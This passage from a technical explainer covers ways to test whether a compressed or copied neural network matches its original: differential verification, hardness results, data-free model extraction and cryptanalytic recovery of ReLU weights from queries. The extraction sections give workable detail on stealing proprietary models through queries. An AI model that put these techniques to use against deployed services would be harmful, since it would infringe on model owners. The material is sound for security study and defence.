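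When its bounds are too loose, VeryDiff halves the region along the input that seems to affect the outputs most. Teuber and colleagues tested it on networks that they or others had pruned and, in some cases, trained further. Each problem consisted of a pair of networks, a region and a property to prove. The longer preprint, *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), reports how many proofs VeryDiff completed with and without the third zonotope.

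| Property | Networks | Problems | Proofs with difference bounds | Proofs without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-equivalence | Aircraft collision avoidance, pruned | 306 | 150 | 149 |
| ε-equivalence | Handwritten digits, pruned | 701 | 352 | 23 |
| ε-equivalence | Handwritten digits, pruned and retrained | 3,200 | 484 | 106 |
| Top-1 equivalence | Handwritten digits, pruned | 1,199 | 885 | 895 |
| Top-1 equivalence | Handwritten digits, pruned and retrained | 2,400 | 1,401 | 1,433 |

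The difference bounds helped a great deal with proving ε-equivalence for the digit networks, which have 784 inputs. They made almost no difference for the aircraft networks, which have only five, perhaps because splitting the input space already works well when it is that small. For Top-1 equivalence, they made performance slightly worse because they took time to calculate and didn't help with the proof.

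Teuber and colleagues argue that this limit applies to differential verification in general. Suppose the verifier has shown that one answer's lead over another differs by at most 0.3 between the two models. Top-1 equivalence must hold for every input in the region, including those where the original's top answer barely leads. On such an input, the copy's lead could be as low as about −0.3, which would change the label. The same problem arises with any bound above zero.

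### Requiring the original to be confident

To get around this, Teuber and colleagues propose δ-Top-1 equivalence, which requires the same top answer only where the original gives its top answer a probability of at least δ. If answer i has a probability of at least δ, its logit must exceed every other logit by at least

ln(δ / (1 − δ))

For δ = 0.9, this is about 2.2. If the verifier has shown that no lead differs by more than 2 between the models, the copy must choose the same answer wherever the original is at least 90% confident.

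VeryDiff checks an answer's lead over the others instead of its probability. With two classes, the lead determines the probability exactly, but with five, an answer can lead each of the others by 2.2 and still have a probability of only 0.69. The proof then covers more inputs than it needs to, which makes it harder to complete but still valid.

Teuber and colleagues tried this on small networks that classify particle jets from CERN's Large Hadron Collider. They made the copies by pruning 10% to 50% of the neurons and training the networks further. Of 1,600 problems, 1,427 had a witness, partly because some of the copies were poor. The smallest network classified about 75% of its data correctly before pruning and 37% after losing half its neurons. VeryDiff found proofs for 77 of the remaining problems, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. On problems that both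 solved, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times faster.

Only part of this advantage comes from tracking the difference. Without the third zonotope, VeryDiff still proved 73 of the problems. The difference bounds mainly saved time, sometimes a lot of it. For one network with 10% of its neurons pruned, VeryDiff took five minutes to prove equivalence at δ = 0.9. Without the difference bounds, it had covered only 19% of the region after ten minutes.

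A developer would still benefit from searching before attempting a proof. On the 701 problems with pruned digit networks, α,β-CROWN completed half as many proofs as VeryDiff but found 110 witnesses, compared with VeryDiff's 62. Teuber and colleagues suspect that α,β-CROWN found more witnesses because it begins with adversarial attacks, which are a kind of search.

### How large can the networks be?

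The largest networks in these tests had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, or about 2.9 million weights. The language model that Blagojevich and Sunderland compared with its 4-bit copy has about 9,000 times as many weights. VeryDiff also failed to settle about three quarters of the 3,200 problems with retrained digit networks within two minutes each. Its advantage shrank when the weights differed more or when the networks had four hidden layers instead of two, so Teuber and colleagues recommend making networks wider rather than deeper if someone will need to verify them.

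For much larger models, *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) checks whether two programs written in different software frameworks carry out the same computation. It also describes TrainVerify, which checks whether splitting a language model's training over many chips preserves the computation and is meant to scale to frontier models. Such a verifier can compare the structure of the two computations and use algebraic rules to show that one can be rewritten as the other. This helps a developer who has moved a model to new software, but it can't show how much rounding or pruning a model's weights changes its answers.

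### Why no known method is always fast

The proof by Jagielski and colleagues that comparing two networks from their weights is NP-hard relies on the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Take the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the target 12. The original ignores its input and always outputs 0. The copy has three inputs, each 0 or 1, that select which numbers to add:

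s = 3·x1 + 5·x2 + 7·x3

It then outputs

max(0, s − 11.5) + max(0, s − 12.5) − 2·max(0, s − 12)

These are the same three neurons that Jagielski and colleagues use to hide a response from queries. Together they output 0.5 when s is 12 and 0 when s is any other whole number.

| Input (x1, x2, x3) | Sum s | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0,0) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1,0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
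| (0,0,1) | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1,0) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0,1) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1,1) | 12 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1,1,1) | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The networks agree on seven of the eight inputs and differ only on (0,1,1), which selects 5 and 7. If the target were 11, no selection would add up to it and the networks would agree on all eight. Anyone who could always decide quickly whether two such networks match could therefore solve subset sum quickly, and with it every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A tester who reads the weights can see the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the target 12, but still has to find out whether any of the numbers add up to the target.

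This example depends on inputs being only 0 or 1. If fractions are allowed, setting all three inputs to 0.8 immediately gives a sum of 12. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that when inputs can be any real numbers, exact equivalence of networks with one hidden layer can be checked efficiently. With two or more hidden layers, the problem is coNP-complete, so finding a witness is as hard as any problem in NP. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves coNP-completeness for ε-equivalence over a region, and Teuber and colleagues prove it for Top-1 equivalence.

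These theorems concern the hardest cases, but many real pairs are easier. VeryDiff found either a proof or a witness for 303 of the 306 aircraft problems.

NP-hardness also doesn't show that the hardest cases take exponential time. Nobody has proved that P and NP are different, so an efficient method could still exist. To get more specific lower bounds, researchers often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for n variables so that every condition in a list holds, each involving three variables. The hypothesis is that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), for example, uses it to derive a lower bound on the time needed to check whether a ReLU layer ever gives two inputs the same output.

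In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, and Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The hypothesis can no longer support a claim that comparing two networks requires exponential time.

The refutation doesn't make the comparison easy, either. Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that results derived from the hypothesis may still be true. The new algorithm also doesn't speed up subset sum, for which the best methods still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n numbers, or about a billion steps for 60 numbers and more than 10^30 for 200. Even for 3-SAT, the gain is purely theoretical so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071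 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers only the region that the tester chose. For the digit networks, many regions consisted of one real image and every image that differs from it by no more than a set limit in each pixel, where the limit was between three and six brightness levels. With a limit of three levels, such a region can contain more than 10^662 images, but that is less than one in 10^1225 of all possible images of that size. If the real image is a handwritten 7, another person's 7 would almost certainly be outside the region.

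Making the region larger often makes the claim false. For example, Tian and colleagues found a disagreement for every compressed copy they tested, so no verifier could prove Top-1 equivalence over all images for any of them. Confidence-based equivalence allows larger regions, but it leaves out the inputs on which the original is unsure. Dutta and colleagues found that compression changes answers mostly where the margin is small, so this guarantee omits many of the inputs on which the copy is most likely to disagree with the original.

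How much a proof guarantees also depends on the tolerance, ε. For the digit networks, Teuber and colleagues set ε to 1, which lets two logits move by almost 1 in opposite directions. A copy could pass and still change the label wherever the original's top answer leads by less than 2. A customer who receives a proof of ε-equivalence needs to know how large that lead usually is.

Most verifiers also treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but the chips that run the network round their results at every step. According to *Revisiting Differential Verification*, no equivalence tool available in 2024 had a principled argument that its results hold under floating-point arithmetic. Teuber and colleagues therefore left quantized networks out of their tests, though they mention QEBVerif, a tool designed for such networks.

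A proof of ε-equivalence can allow for some rounding. If rounding moves each model's outputs by at most 0.001, a proof for ε = 0.05 still guarantees that the deployed models differ by less than 0.052, but someone must first establish the 0.001 limit. A proof of Top-1 equivalence has no such margin on inputs where two answers nearly tie. Xie and colleagues found that merely converting a classifier to a phone format can change its label on such inputs.

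The verifier may contain errors. In 13 of the tests by Teuber and colleagues, the verifier Marabou returned a false witness for networks that every other tool had proved equivalent. Running both models on a false witness immediately shows that it is wrong, but a false proof of equivalence is much harder to notice.

Engineers can also verify some of the hardware. *EquivFusion* (2026) describes a tool that compares a circuit design with the PyTorch program it is supposed to implement. In one example, the tool proved the two equivalent with 8-bit inputs and outputs. When the developers extended the outputs to 32 bits, the tool found that the design and the program no longer matched.

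## Does training a copy on its disagreements make it match?

A developer can use a disagreement to repair a copy as well as to test it, by training the copy to give the original's answer on that input and then searching for another disagreement. Data-free model extraction, which researchers usually study as a form of theft, builds an entire copy this way. It starts with an untrained network and no real data, and trains the network only on synthesized inputs and the original's answers to them. The resulting copies can score almost as well as their originals, but they still disagree with the originals on many ordinary images.

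### The loop

Copying is much easier with the right data. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) tried to copy a classifier that labels 95.5% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly by querying it with images from other datasets. The copy reached 93.5% accuracy with CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. It reached at most 66.6% with SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and only 37.2% with handwritten digits. Someone without suitable photographs needs another source of inputs.

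Truong and colleagues use an image generator like DiffGAN's, but theirs never sees a real image. It learns only which images make the copy and the original disagree. The objective is

min_C max_G E_z[ L( O(G(z)), C(G(z)) ) ]

where O is the original, C the copy and G(z) the image that the generator makes from a list of random numbers z. L measures how far apart the two models' outputs are, and E_z is the average over random z. Training changes the generator's weights to raise this average and the copy's weights to lower it, while the original stays fixed.

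In each round, the copier trains the generator on one batch of images. The generator then produces five new batches, the original labels them, and the copier trains the copy to reproduce those answers. The rounds continue until the query budget runs out.

### Getting a gradient from a black box

To train the generator, the copier needs to know how a small change to an image would change the disagreement. For the copy, the gradient gives the exact answer. The original is a black box, so the copier has to estimate its part by sending it slightly altered images. For an image x with d pixel values, the estimate is

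(d/m) · Σ_i [ (L(x + ε·u_i) − L(x)) / ε ] · u_i

where u_1 to u_m are random directions and ε is a small step. If a step in some direction raises the disagreement, the estimate points that way, and if it lowers the disagreement, the estimate points the opposite way. The copier does this for the image, which has 3,072 numbers, and not for the generator's millions of weights. The copier owns the generator, so ordinary gradients can carry the estimate back to its weights.

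A very rough estimate of the gradient is enough. With one random direction, five sevenths of the queries go to training the copy and the rest to estimating gradients. With ten directions, the estimates are better, but only five sixteenths of the queries go to training the copy. Truong and colleagues needed about 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one direction, and 20 million with ten. But when they reversed the estimate at random half the time, the copy's accuracy never rose above 20%.

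### Why the choice of loss matters

The usual loss for training one network to imitate another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares their probabilities. It becomes very flat as the two models get close. Suppose the original gives one of two classes a probability of 0.9. The KL divergence is 0.037 if the copy gives that class 0.8, and 0.0005 if the copy gives it 0.89. Shrinking the gap in probability by a factor of 10 therefore shrinks the loss by a factor of about 70. As a result, the generator gets almost no signal about where the remaining differences are, just when they have become hard to find.

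Truong and colleagues instead add up the absolute differences between the two models' logits. In the same example, this loss falls from 0.81 to 0.11, a drop of less than a factor of 8. Computing it requires logits, but most services return probabilities at best. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so probabilities alone don't determine the logits. To estimate them, Truong and colleagues take the logarithm of each probability and subtract the average of those logarithms. This works because the logits of the classifiers they checked average almost exactly zero.

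With this loss, the CIFAR-10 copy reached 88.1% accuracy after 20 million queries. It reached 76.7% with KL divergence and 73.2% without the correction to the logits. On SVHN, the copy reached 95.2% after 2 million queries, compared with 96.2% for the original. That task is easier, since even a copy trained on answers to pure noise got more than 84%.

These figures are accuracies. Truong and colleagues define the goal as matching the original's predictions on its own kind of data, which is fidelity, but they don't report fidelity in their main results. The accuracies only give a range for it. If the original is right on 95.5% of the test images and the copy on 88.1%, both must be right on at least 83.6%, and they must differ on at least 7.4%, so fidelity is between 83.6% and 92.6%.

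### A second copy in place of the original

Estimating gradients costs queries, and it fails with hard-label access because a tiny change to an image almost never changes the label. Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, avoid the estimate by training two copies, C1 and C2, from different random starting weights. Their generator looks for images on which the two copies disagree with each other. The triangle inequality justifies this:

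‖C1(x) − C2(x)‖ ≤ ‖C1(x) − O(x)‖ + ‖C2(x) − O(x)‖

If the copies disagree on an image, at least one of them differs from the original on that image. The copier has both copies' weights, so it can compute exact gradients and train the generator without querying the original.

The inequality works in only one direction, so two copies can be close to each other while both are far from the original. Suppose the original gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, one copy gives it 0.6 and the other 0.5. The copies are 0.1 apart, although their distances from the original add up to 0.7. If both gave it 0.5, they would agree, and training would not push the generator to produce that image, even though each copy would be 0.4 from the original.

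Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues (2023), in *DisGUIDE*, also train two copies. They add a reward for images that spread over all the classes, as judged by the copies, and a memory of up to a million earlier images and answers, on which the copies can train again without new queries. Saving queries matters because 20 million could cost up to $100,000, by their estimate. DisGUIDE matched the 2020 method's 88.1% accuracy after about 3 million queries.

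*CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single generator with eight. It generates more images than it needs and sends the original the ones the copies disagree on most, balanced across classes. It also balances its memory across classes and tends to keep the images that are hardest for the copies. With hard labels, the number of classes doesn't have to be known in advance, because the method adds a class whenever the original returns a new label.

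The table shows the main results on photographs. In the third column, "scores" means the original returned probabilities, and "labels" means it returned only its top answer. The fidelity figures for DisGUIDE come from reruns in the CaBaGE paper.

| Method | Dataset | Access | Queries | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-Free Model Extraction | CIFAR-10 | scores | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% | not reported |
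| Dual Students | CIFAR-10 | scores | 20 million | 95.5% | 91.3% | not reported |
| DisGUIDE | CIFAR-10 | scores | 20 million | 95.5% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| CaBaGE | CIFAR-10 | scores | 20 million | 95.5% | 94.4% | 97.3% |
| Dual Students | CIFAR-100 | scores | 20 million | 78.0% | 45.3% | not reported |
| DisGUIDE | CIFAR-100 | scores | 10 million | 77.5% | 69.5% | 77.6% |
| CaBaGE | CIFAR-100 | scores | 10 million | 77.52% | 75.96% | 89.6% |
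| DisGUIDE | CIFAR-100 | labels | 10 million | 77.5% | 58.7% | 63.9% |
| CaBaGE | CIFAR-100 | labels | 10 million | 77.5% | 64.5% | 70.5% |

CaBaGE's CIFAR-100 copy, trained on scores, is within 1.6 points of the original's accuracy, but its fidelity is 89.6%, so the two models give different answers to about one test photograph in ten. Some of this disagreement may be unavoidable, since separately trained networks disagree even when they learn from the same data.

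These results also depend on a very large number of queries. With 250,000 queries and hard labels, CaBaGE's copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached only 26% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing.

One experiment nearly isolates the effect of the disagreements. Beetham and colleagues took finished copies made by DFMS-HL, an earlier hard-label method whose generator is trained to produce balanced classes and to resemble a set of artificial images, but not to find disagreements. They then ran their own loop on these copies for another million queries. Accuracy rose from 79.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10, but only from 35.8% to 36.4% on CIFAR-100. They didn't report fidelity, and some of the accuracy gain may come from the extra queries alone.

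### Results from 2025 and 2026

Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, found that a copy's accuracy can swing widely during the loop. In one DisGUIDE run on CIFAR-10, the copy was 51.4% accurate after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% accurate after 8.8 million. They attribute this to the generator, whose images change in character every time its weights change, so that the copy keeps having to learn something new. A thief without real data can't see these swings and may stop at a bad moment. (A developer repairing a compressed model has test data and could simply keep the best version.)

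Their method, MetaDFME, trains the generator for a couple of trial steps, then moves its stored weights only part of the way toward the result. This favors features that stay useful from round to round. With hard labels and 10 million queries, MetaDFME reached 85.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 81.8% and 50.2% for DisGUIDE under the same conditions. DisGUIDE did worse here than in its own paper. Nguyen and colleagues say that paper rescaled the original's data to match the range of the generator's images, which a real thief could rarely do. They measured only accuracy because they were studying theft, not preparation for further attacks.

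*Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) reports both accuracy and fidelity, and demonstrates data-free attacks that use fewer than 40,000 queries. According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), data-free extraction is no longer limited to images.

### When the generator stops finding disagreements

As the loop runs, the copier can track how much disagreement the generator produces. If the disagreement falls toward zero, the copy may now match the original, but the generator may instead have collapsed, making only a few kinds of image. The copy quickly learns the right answers for those images, so the disagreement falls even if the two models still differ everywhere else. If the loop uses KL divergence, the generator's gradients may also have become too small to be useful.

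Two copies could also settle on the same wrong answers, since the generator never compares either of them with the original. Rosenthal and colleagues warn of this in the DisGUIDE paper, though they didn't see it in their own experiments on photographs. It probably did happen when they later ran DisGUIDE on a simple digit classifier for the CaBaGE paper. With 25,000 queries, the copy's accuracy was 11.35% in all three runs. Exactly 1,135 of the 10,000 standard test images show the digit 1, so the copies were almost certainly answering 1 to everything. Two such copies never give different labels, so the generator could find no disagreements even though the original, which was 98.25% accurate, disagreed with both copies on most digits. CaBaGE averaged 57% accuracy on the same classifier.

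More queries don't necessarily help. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026) tested data-free copying of graph neural networks, which classify items by using the links between them. On a dataset called Computers, it ran one method with ten random seeds at each query limit. With 687 queries, three of the ten copies put every item in the same class, and average fidelity was 47%. With 13,752 queries, six copies did so, and average fidelity was 44%.

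In a milder form of collapse, the generator rarely produces images of certain classes. This happened in Beetham and colleagues' CIFAR-100 runs, with the same classes underrepresented each time. A copy could be wrong about such a class throughout the training loop without producing much disagreement. CaBaGE reduces this risk by using eight generators, since one can produce images of classes that another misses. But it uses the copies' own labels to measure the balance of new images, and those labels may be wrong.

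Even if the generator keeps working, success on its images doesn't guarantee success on real ones. *MISLEADER* (2025) proves a bound on how much worse a data-free copy can do on real queries. The idea is simple. If neither model's output changes by more than L times the distance an input moves, the gap between them changes by at most 2L times that distance. Therefore

average gap on real inputs ≤ average gap on generated inputs + 2L·W

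where W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the generated images to turn them into real ones. If each pixel has to change by a tenth of its range, W is about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image. Even with L as low as 1, the last term is then 11, while two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. And a copier with no real data doesn't know W in the first place.

### Has anyone searched the finished copy?

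The disagreement that remains at the end of the loop is a biased test, because the copy has trained on images from the same generator. A fairer test would freeze the copy and run a different search on it, such as DFLARE starting from real photographs, or a new generator with a different seed. None of these papers reports such a test, only tests of the finished copy on ordinary images.

The closest evidence comes from a test of adversarial attacks by Beetham and colleagues. They altered CIFAR-10 images to fool the copy, changing each pixel by at most 3 of its 255 brightness levels. Images made to fool a copy trained on scores also fooled the original 91.0% of the time. The rate was 62.2% for a copy trained on labels and 55.0% for a network trained separately on the original's own data. The loop had therefore made the copy trained on scores much more like the original on images close to real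 ones, where separately trained networks often disagree.

This test searches for images that fool the copy and counts each one that also fools the original as a success. An image that fools only the copy is a disagreement, but the results don't separate these images from those that fooled neither model. They also don't show whether the two models give the same wrong answer when both are fooled.

A fresh search would almost certainly find disagreements in any of these copies. For CaBaGE's CIFAR-100 copy, checking about ten random test photographs would probably be enough to find one. A more informative test would be to run the same search before and after the loop and compare how long each takes, or to measure fidelity separately on real images, altered images and the output of a new generator.

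A tester who does this through a public service may run into defenses against model theft. Gurve, Behera and colleagues (2024) observe in *MisGUIDE* that many of the generator's queries look nothing like the original's data. Their defense flags such queries and deliberately answers some of them wrongly to spoil the thief's training set. An honest tester using synthesized inputs would get wrong answers too, and could mistake them for real disagreements.

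### What active learning guarantees

In active learning, a learner chooses which inputs to have labeled. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) points out that a thief who queries a model does the same thing, with the original model supplying the labels. If an algorithm can learn every function in a class to within an error ε by querying q inputs that it makes up itself, a thief can run it unchanged to steal any model in that class to within the same error, also with q queries.

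This makes models with a flat boundary cheap to steal. Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied one that classifies 64-pixel images of digits with 900 queries, which would have cost 9 cents at Amazon's prices. When the original gave wrong answers to a random 40% of queries, they used Chen and colleagues' noise-tolerant method and needed 36,546 queries, which would have cost $3.65.

The error here is the distance between the two models' weight vectors, each scaled to length 1. The 900 queries reduced it to 0.0001. If inputs point in all directions equally often, the models then disagree on about one input in 31,000. But Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that this distance often doesn't track the error rate on real data, most of which may lie near the decision boundary. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover accuracy or fidelity as measured in the other papers.

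Training on disagreements also fails if the original's errors are concentrated among the inputs the learner queries. One defense slightly changes the decision boundary for each query, so inputs far from the boundary get the right label while those close to it get a nearly random one. The efficient algorithms failed against this defense because they mostly query inputs near the boundary. Random queries still worked because most were farther from the boundary, but reaching an error of 0.001 took about 10 million queries.

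As with verification, the most important condition is knowing what class of function the original belongs to. If the original is a decision tree and the learner assumes a flat boundary, there may be no flat boundary that fits the answers. For deep networks, Chandrasekaran and colleagues say it is very complicated to analyze how each answer narrows down the possible functions, and they leave that to future work.

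Methods with two copies use the same idea but lack the guarantee. Query by committee, an older active learning technique, keeps several candidate functions and gets labels for inputs on which they disagree. *Army of Thieves* (2024) uses a group of copies in this way to decide which inputs to send to the original. But two networks trained on the same answers represent only a tiny part of the functions that could still fit those answers, and comparing the two can't reveal a difference from the original that they share.

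## When can queries recover a network exactly?

Training a copy on the original's answers brings it closer to the original but rarely makes the two equal. If the original is built from ReLU neurons, a tester can sometimes calculate its weights from its answers instead, which produces a copy that agrees with the original on every input, apart from rounding errors. This is possible because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its output consists of flat pieces that meet at bends, and each bend marks where one neuron switches on or off.

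### One neuron

Suppose the original is

f(x) = 2 · max(0, 3x − 6)

and the tester can see only its outputs. Queries at 0 and 0.1 both return 0, so the slope there is 0. Queries at 4.9 and 5 return 17.4 and 18, so the slope there is 6. If there is only one bend between 0 and 5, it must be where these two straight lines meet, which is x = 2. A fifth query, at 2, returns 0, as both lines predict. The tester concludes that the function is

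6 · max(0, x − 2)

This is the same function with different weights. The original's 3, −6 and 2 have become 1, −2 and 6, which only rescales the neuron, so no query could show which set the original uses.

The input x = 2 is a critical point of the neuron, meaning the sum inside the ReLU is zero there. Jagielski and colleagues use this five-query method because binary search needs about one query for each bit of precision, while intersecting two lines gives more than 20 bits with a fixed number of queries. The fifth query checks whether the interval contains only one bend. If the network had a second neuron that added max(0, x − 4), the slope at 5 would be 7 and the lines would meet at about x = 2.29. With only one bend, the output there would be 0, but this network would return about 1.71. The tester would then know that there is more than one bend and could search smaller intervals.

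The change in slope doesn't show on which side of the bend the neuron is active. The slope of 6 · max(0, 2 − x) goes from −6 to 0 at x = 2, which is also an increase of 6. With a single neuron, the tester can tell because the output is flat on the inactive side. In a larger network, the other neurons add slopes on both sides, so the tester needs another way to identify the active side. Researchers call this recovering the neuron's sign.

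### One hidden layer

Jagielski and colleagues recover networks with one hidden layer, which have the form

f(x) = Σ_i a_i · max(0, w_i·x + b_i) + c

where x is a list of d numbers, w_i and b_i are the incoming weights and constant of hidden neuron i, and a_i is its outgoing weight. The attack has four steps.

It starts by drawing a random line through the input space and finding the bends along it. Each w_i·x + b_i rises or falls steadily along the line, so a long enough line crosses exactly one critical point for each neuron, unless it runs parallel to a neuron's boundary.

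At each critical point, the tester then measures how much the slope changes in each input direction. The other neurons contribute equally on both sides of the bend and cancel out, which leaves the size of a_i·w_ij for input j. For the neuron 2 · max(0, 3x1 − 4x2 − 6), the slope changes by 6 in the x1 direction and by 8 in the x2 direction, so the sizes of the two weights are in the ratio 3 to 4. To compare their signs, the tester moves along both inputs at once. The slope would change by 14 if the signs matched, but it changes by 2, so they are opposite. The tester can then solve for the constant b_i, because the sum is zero at the critical point.

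The third step determines which side of each neuron is active. The tester looks for an input at which every hidden neuron receives zero, and for a direction that changes only neuron i. The output changes only when the tester moves along that direction toward neuron i's active side. This step requires the network to have more inputs than hidden neurons, since otherwise the tester may not be able to keep all the other neurons unchanged.

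Once the hidden layer is known, only the outgoing weights and c remain unknown. The output depends on them linearly, so the tester can solve for them by least squares from the answers already collected.

Recovered copies of handwritten-digit classifiers with up to 50,000 parameters gave the same label as the original on all 10,000 test images. With 100,000 parameters, the copy and the original differed on two. The number of queries grew in proportion to the number of parameters, from about 150,000 queries for 12,500 parameters to 1.2 million for 100,000. The errors came from the slope measurements, about one in 10,000 of which failed. A failed measurement makes one weight wrong, which also makes the neuron's constant wrong, and that constant affects the neuron's output on every input. Jagielski and colleagues fixed most of these errors with additional training, which kept agreement at 99.31%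 for a network with 400,000 parameters.

A recovered copy can agree with the original on test images without being functionally equivalent to it. Carlini and colleagues tested this method in 2020 on two single-output digit networks. They found inputs, with every pixel in its normal range, on which the outputs of the original and the copy could differ by about 23 for the smaller network and 34 for the larger.

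### Peeling off layers

Their own attack reduced that worst-case error to less than a ten-millionth and also worked on deeper networks. They treat the weights like a cipher's secret key and choose inputs to expose them. The attack recovers the first layer, calculates its outputs, and then recovers the second layer in the same way.

One problem with deeper networks is that a bend may come from any layer, and nothing about it shows which one. Carlini and colleagues run the weight calculation at every critical point as if the point belonged to the layer they are working on. Critical points that come from the same neuron in that layer give the same weights. Results from points in deeper layers depend on which earlier neurons are active at each point, so they almost never match and the tester can throw them out.

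The tester also can't set the inputs of an inner layer directly. At any point, an average of half the neurons feeding into that layer are switched off, and the weights on their connections to it have no effect. Each critical point therefore reveals only some of a neuron's weights. The tester combines partial results from several points by scaling them until they match on the weights they share.

Small errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could ruin the recovery of the third completely. Carlini and colleagues therefore added a refinement step that doubles the number of correct bits before moving to the next layer. The table gives some of their results. The last column is the largest difference between the two models' outputs on any input with values between 0 and 1.

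| Neurons in each hidden layer | Parameters | Queries | Largest output difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 128 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 40, 20 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

These results assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and the size of each, can send any real numbers as input, and sees the raw output. They also assume that the original calculates in 64-bit arithmetic and that every activation function is a ReLU. Carlini and colleagues expected that later work could relax most of these assumptions, but not the one about ReLUs, because their attack needs a piecewise linear function.

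The attack was also slow at recovering signs. Unless the layers narrow enough from one to the next, the attacker has to try combinations of signs, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ of them. Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed this obstacle in 2024 with a statistical test that takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Starting at a critical point, they nudge the input both ways along the direction that affects the target neuron most. The output tends to move further on the side where the neuron is active, so they repeat this at many critical points and take a majority vote. They used the test on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, but tested only the recovery of signs and took the rest of the weights as known.

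In *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) combined the two methods and recovered a digit classifier with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes. Almost all of that time went into recovering the weights rather than the signs. They also found that, for many models, more votes stopped increasing the number of correct signs after about 25 repetitions, because some neurons have weights so similar to their neighbors' that a nudge can't single them out.

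### When the tester sees only labels

With hard-label access, the tester can't see most bends. If the original labels every nearby image "dog", the label doesn't change when a neuron switches on. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024), presented at Eurocrypt 2025, gets around this by using the decision boundary between labels such as "dog" and "car". The boundary is made of flat pieces, and it bends wherever it crosses a neuron's critical points.

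To find such a bend, the tester takes one input with each label and searches between them for a point on the boundary, then finds a second boundary point nearby. The line through these two points stays on the boundary until the boundary bends. The tester then measures the boundary's orientation on each side of the bend.

With three inputs, the flat pieces are parts of planes, and two of them meet in a line, which is the bend. This line lies in the plane of critical points of the neuron that made the bend. Many planes contain the same line, so the tester needs a second bend made by the same neuron. Two unrelated lines in space almost never lie in a common plane, so if two bends do, the same neuron very probably made both, and together they give its weights up to scale and sign. The same reasoning works with thousands of inputs. For deeper layers, the tester first expresses the bends in terms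 of the outputs of the layers already recovered.

To find the target neuron's sign, the tester starts at a bend in the boundary and follows the boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer causes another bend. The next bend usually comes sooner on the active side, because the target neuron's output keeps changing there and pushes later neurons toward their critical points faster. Later neurons changed only about 1.2 times as fast on the active side, so the tester needs a majority vote over roughly 100 to 1,000 bends.

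Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 935,370 parameters and 832 neurons in four hidden layers. They recovered every sign correctly and most weights to at least 18 bits of precision. They needed a few thousand bends for the first layer and up to millions for later layers. Recovering the weights took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and recovering the signs took another 8.5 hours.

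However, this demonstration tested individual parts of the method and used information that a black-box tester wouldn't have. The program read the gradients from the network instead of estimating them from labels, and assumed that all earlier layers had been recovered perfectly. The reported time also leaves out comparing every pair of bends to find those that belong together. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, estimate that comparing 100,000 bends for the first layer alone would take that method about 826,000 hours (94 years) on their computer.

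### Neurons that almost never switch off

A more basic objection is that the attack may not take polynomial time. The polynomial-time claim assumes the tester can find bends for every neuron with a reasonable number of queries. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) argue in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that this assumption fails in deep networks because some neurons are active on almost every input. They call these neurons "persistent" and call neurons that are almost never active "dead".

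A neuron in a later layer can be persistent because earlier ReLUs never output negative numbers. Suppose it computes max(0, h + 1), where h is the output of an earlier ReLU. The sum is always at least 1, so the neuron never switches off. It has no critical point, so no query can reveal a bend. A neuron that computes max(0, 100 − h) does switch off when h goes above 100, but the tester may never find such an input.

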